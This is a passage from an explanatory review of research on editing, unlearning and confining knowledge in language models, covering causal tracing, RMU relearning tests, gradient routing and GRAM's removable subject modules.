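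Small side effects can also add up over many edits. A feed-forward layer in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically overlap by about 1/80. One edit would shift an unrelated subject by just over 1% of the edit's size. After 1,000 edits of equal size in random directions, the total shift would be about √1000/80, or 40% of the size of a single edit. The activations of related subjects presumably overlap more than random directions do, so edits should shift those subjects more.

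*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Wanli Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the usual tests greatly overstated how well edits work. Editing methods scored about 96% in earlier tests, which fed the model the correct words as it answered, but only 38.5% when the model had to write the answer itself. They also failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row.

### Does the location of a fact tell you where to edit?

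In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested an assumption behind this method, that edits work best where causal tracing finds a fact stored. They edited many facts at different layers and compared the results with the traces. Some layers were better for editing than others, but the trace for a particular fact barely helped predict which layer would work best for it. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little.

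The residual stream may explain this. Tracing shows where information about Seattle passes through the network. An edit only has to add something to the stream that later layers will read as a different city, and it may be able to do that before or after the point that tracing identifies. So a successful edit does not show that the edited weights stored the fact.

Hase and colleagues' result weakens a common argument for modules. Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Position*, treat model editing and merging as evidence that specific skills correspond to localized sets of parameters, although they add that module boundaries are not local in the raw weights. Hase and colleagues' result suggests that editing shows only where a skill can be influenced, which may be in many places.

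A change to the weights can also alter which parts matter. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares several ways of choosing which parameters to change, including MEMIT, a method that edits many facts at once. Methods that use gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the result, did best. The paper explains that gradients can partly predict which components will be critical after the update, while an analysis of the original model's components may be out of date by then.

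Important weights are not necessarily good ones to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, on school science questions. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, no better than guessing. When they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix, accuracy rose to 64%, though they ran this comparison only once. A method called LoRA reached 67%. It adds the product of two thin matrices to each attention matrix, which changes nearly all of that matrix's weights in a coordinated way.

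### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning methods try to remove a whole subject, such as knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, from a trained model. One method, RMU, trains the model further so that texts on the unwanted subject produce scrambled internal representations, while other texts produce nearly the same representations as before.

The simplest way to check whether knowledge of a subject has been removed is to test the model with questions about it, but a wrong answer may only mean that the model no longer uses information it still stores. A stricter check is to retrain the model on the subject and measure how quickly its old performance returns. A model never trained on the subject gives a fair comparison, because it will also improve with the same training.

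Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, ran this test on 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning biology with RMU, a model needed 50 steps of retraining to match one trained on everything. Models trained without the biology articles needed 325 steps, or 350 if the researchers had also left out medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. Most of the biology was therefore probably still in the weights after unlearning.

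Deleting components from an ordinary model may not remove a concept for long. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, cite a study in which pruned models relearned the removed concept very quickly. They suggest that the exact set of weights for a task may be very hard to find after training, and that the limited success of circuit searches is further evidence of this.

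Unlearning can also disturb knowledge it should leave intact. *GRIP* (2026) examines this in unlearning knowledge about cyberattacks from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Changing the experts in one layer alters the residual vectors that reach the next router, which may then send ordinary texts to different experts. This happens even when the researchers freeze the weights of every router.

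### Confining knowledge during training

Researchers can avoid searching for the right weights by deciding in advance where the knowledge should go. Ordinary training calculates a gradient for every weight and uses it to adjust that weight after each batch of text. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments so that texts on a chosen subject mainly change a chosen part of the network, which researchers can then delete.

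Cloud and colleagues first tried this on children's stories, with a model of 28 million parameters. They treated any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland as unwanted, which covered a fifth of the stories. They added extra neurons to some layers and steered the learning from selected words in the unwanted stories towards those neurons, which they deleted after training. They then trained the model briefly on the other stories, which repaired some of the damage.

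When the researchers had labelled only some of the forest stories, deleting the extra neurons removed more of what the model could do with the subject than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. They attribute this to what they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests, they also help to predict unlabelled forest stories, so the rest of the network learns less about forests. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one number in the residual stream, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that number too.

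However, the model did worse on the stories it was meant to keep, and its performance fell further as the researchers routed more stories. After correction for this general damage, the method resisted relearning no better than RMU when every forest story was labelled.

A test on a larger model, with 700 million parameters, had a similar problem. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons were at least as important for ordinary text. After a little repair on web text, followed by retraining on two virology documents, the increases were 0.18 on virology texts and 0.03 on web text. The deletion therefore did more lasting damage on virology than on web text, but this difference appeared only after the rest of the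 network had adapted.

### Training the network to work without the part

Later methods train the remaining network to work without the removable part from the beginning. Shilov and colleagues set aside 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in every layer for biology. They then treated three groups of Wikipedia articles differently:

- Articles labelled as biology ran through the whole network but adjusted only the parameters set aside.
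- A tenth of the other articles ran with those parameters at zero, so the rest of the network learned to do without them.
- The remaining articles, which might contain some biology, ran and adjusted the whole network as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. The resulting model did worse on biology than models trained on filtered articles that did equally well on general subjects. The method slightly increased error on general subjects, by about as much as training with 5% less compute would.

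The model needed 350 steps to relearn biology, seven times as many as after RMU and the same number as with the stricter filter. Part of this resistance to relearning may come from the model's slightly worse general performance. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that had the same general performance, its advantage over the weaker filter disappeared in the later stages of retraining.

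Absorption was strong in a test that aimed to remove Spanish from models trained on English and Spanish stories. The researchers left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but all of these models are very small by current standards.

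### Several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small feed-forward module for each subject next to the main feed-forward part of every layer. Text on a subject runs through the main part and that subject's module. Training on that text always updates the module but only sometimes updates the main part. During training on general text, GRAM sometimes switches on a random module so that the main part learns to work with or without it.

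After training, the developer chooses which modules to switch on, and the model has no router. For example, the developer could give a virology laboratory a model with the virology module and everyone else a model without it. Filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each version.

Like the Goodfire team, the researchers expressed each result as an equivalent share of ordinary training. In a small model trained on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the special topics whose modules were on, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered stories. On general stories, GRAM scored 0.94 and the filtered models scored 0.96.

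The 800-million-parameter tests covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM did nearly as well as an ordinary model on general text and removed each subject as well as filtering did. Switching on several modules together did no harm. As model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between models with and without a subject grew, while the loss on other text stayed small. This is the best evidence so far that such separation holds at larger scale, though the largest commercial models are hundreds of times bigger.

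During retraining, removed subjects returned about as slowly as in filtered models, and much more slowly than after unlearning. But the retraining used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect that more retraining would bring back part of the knowledge even in filtered models.

Each module relies on the main network's attention layers and feed-forward parts, so it can't work on its own. The main network depends little on the modules and works without them.

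Deleting a module also can't remove what the model learns from the rest of the text. One of the special topics in the small story model was stories about a deadline. With that module off, GRAM still scored 0.61 on these stories, and a model trained without any of them scored 0.65. Predicting a story about a deadline mostly requires knowledge of English and of stories, which the main network needs for everything else.
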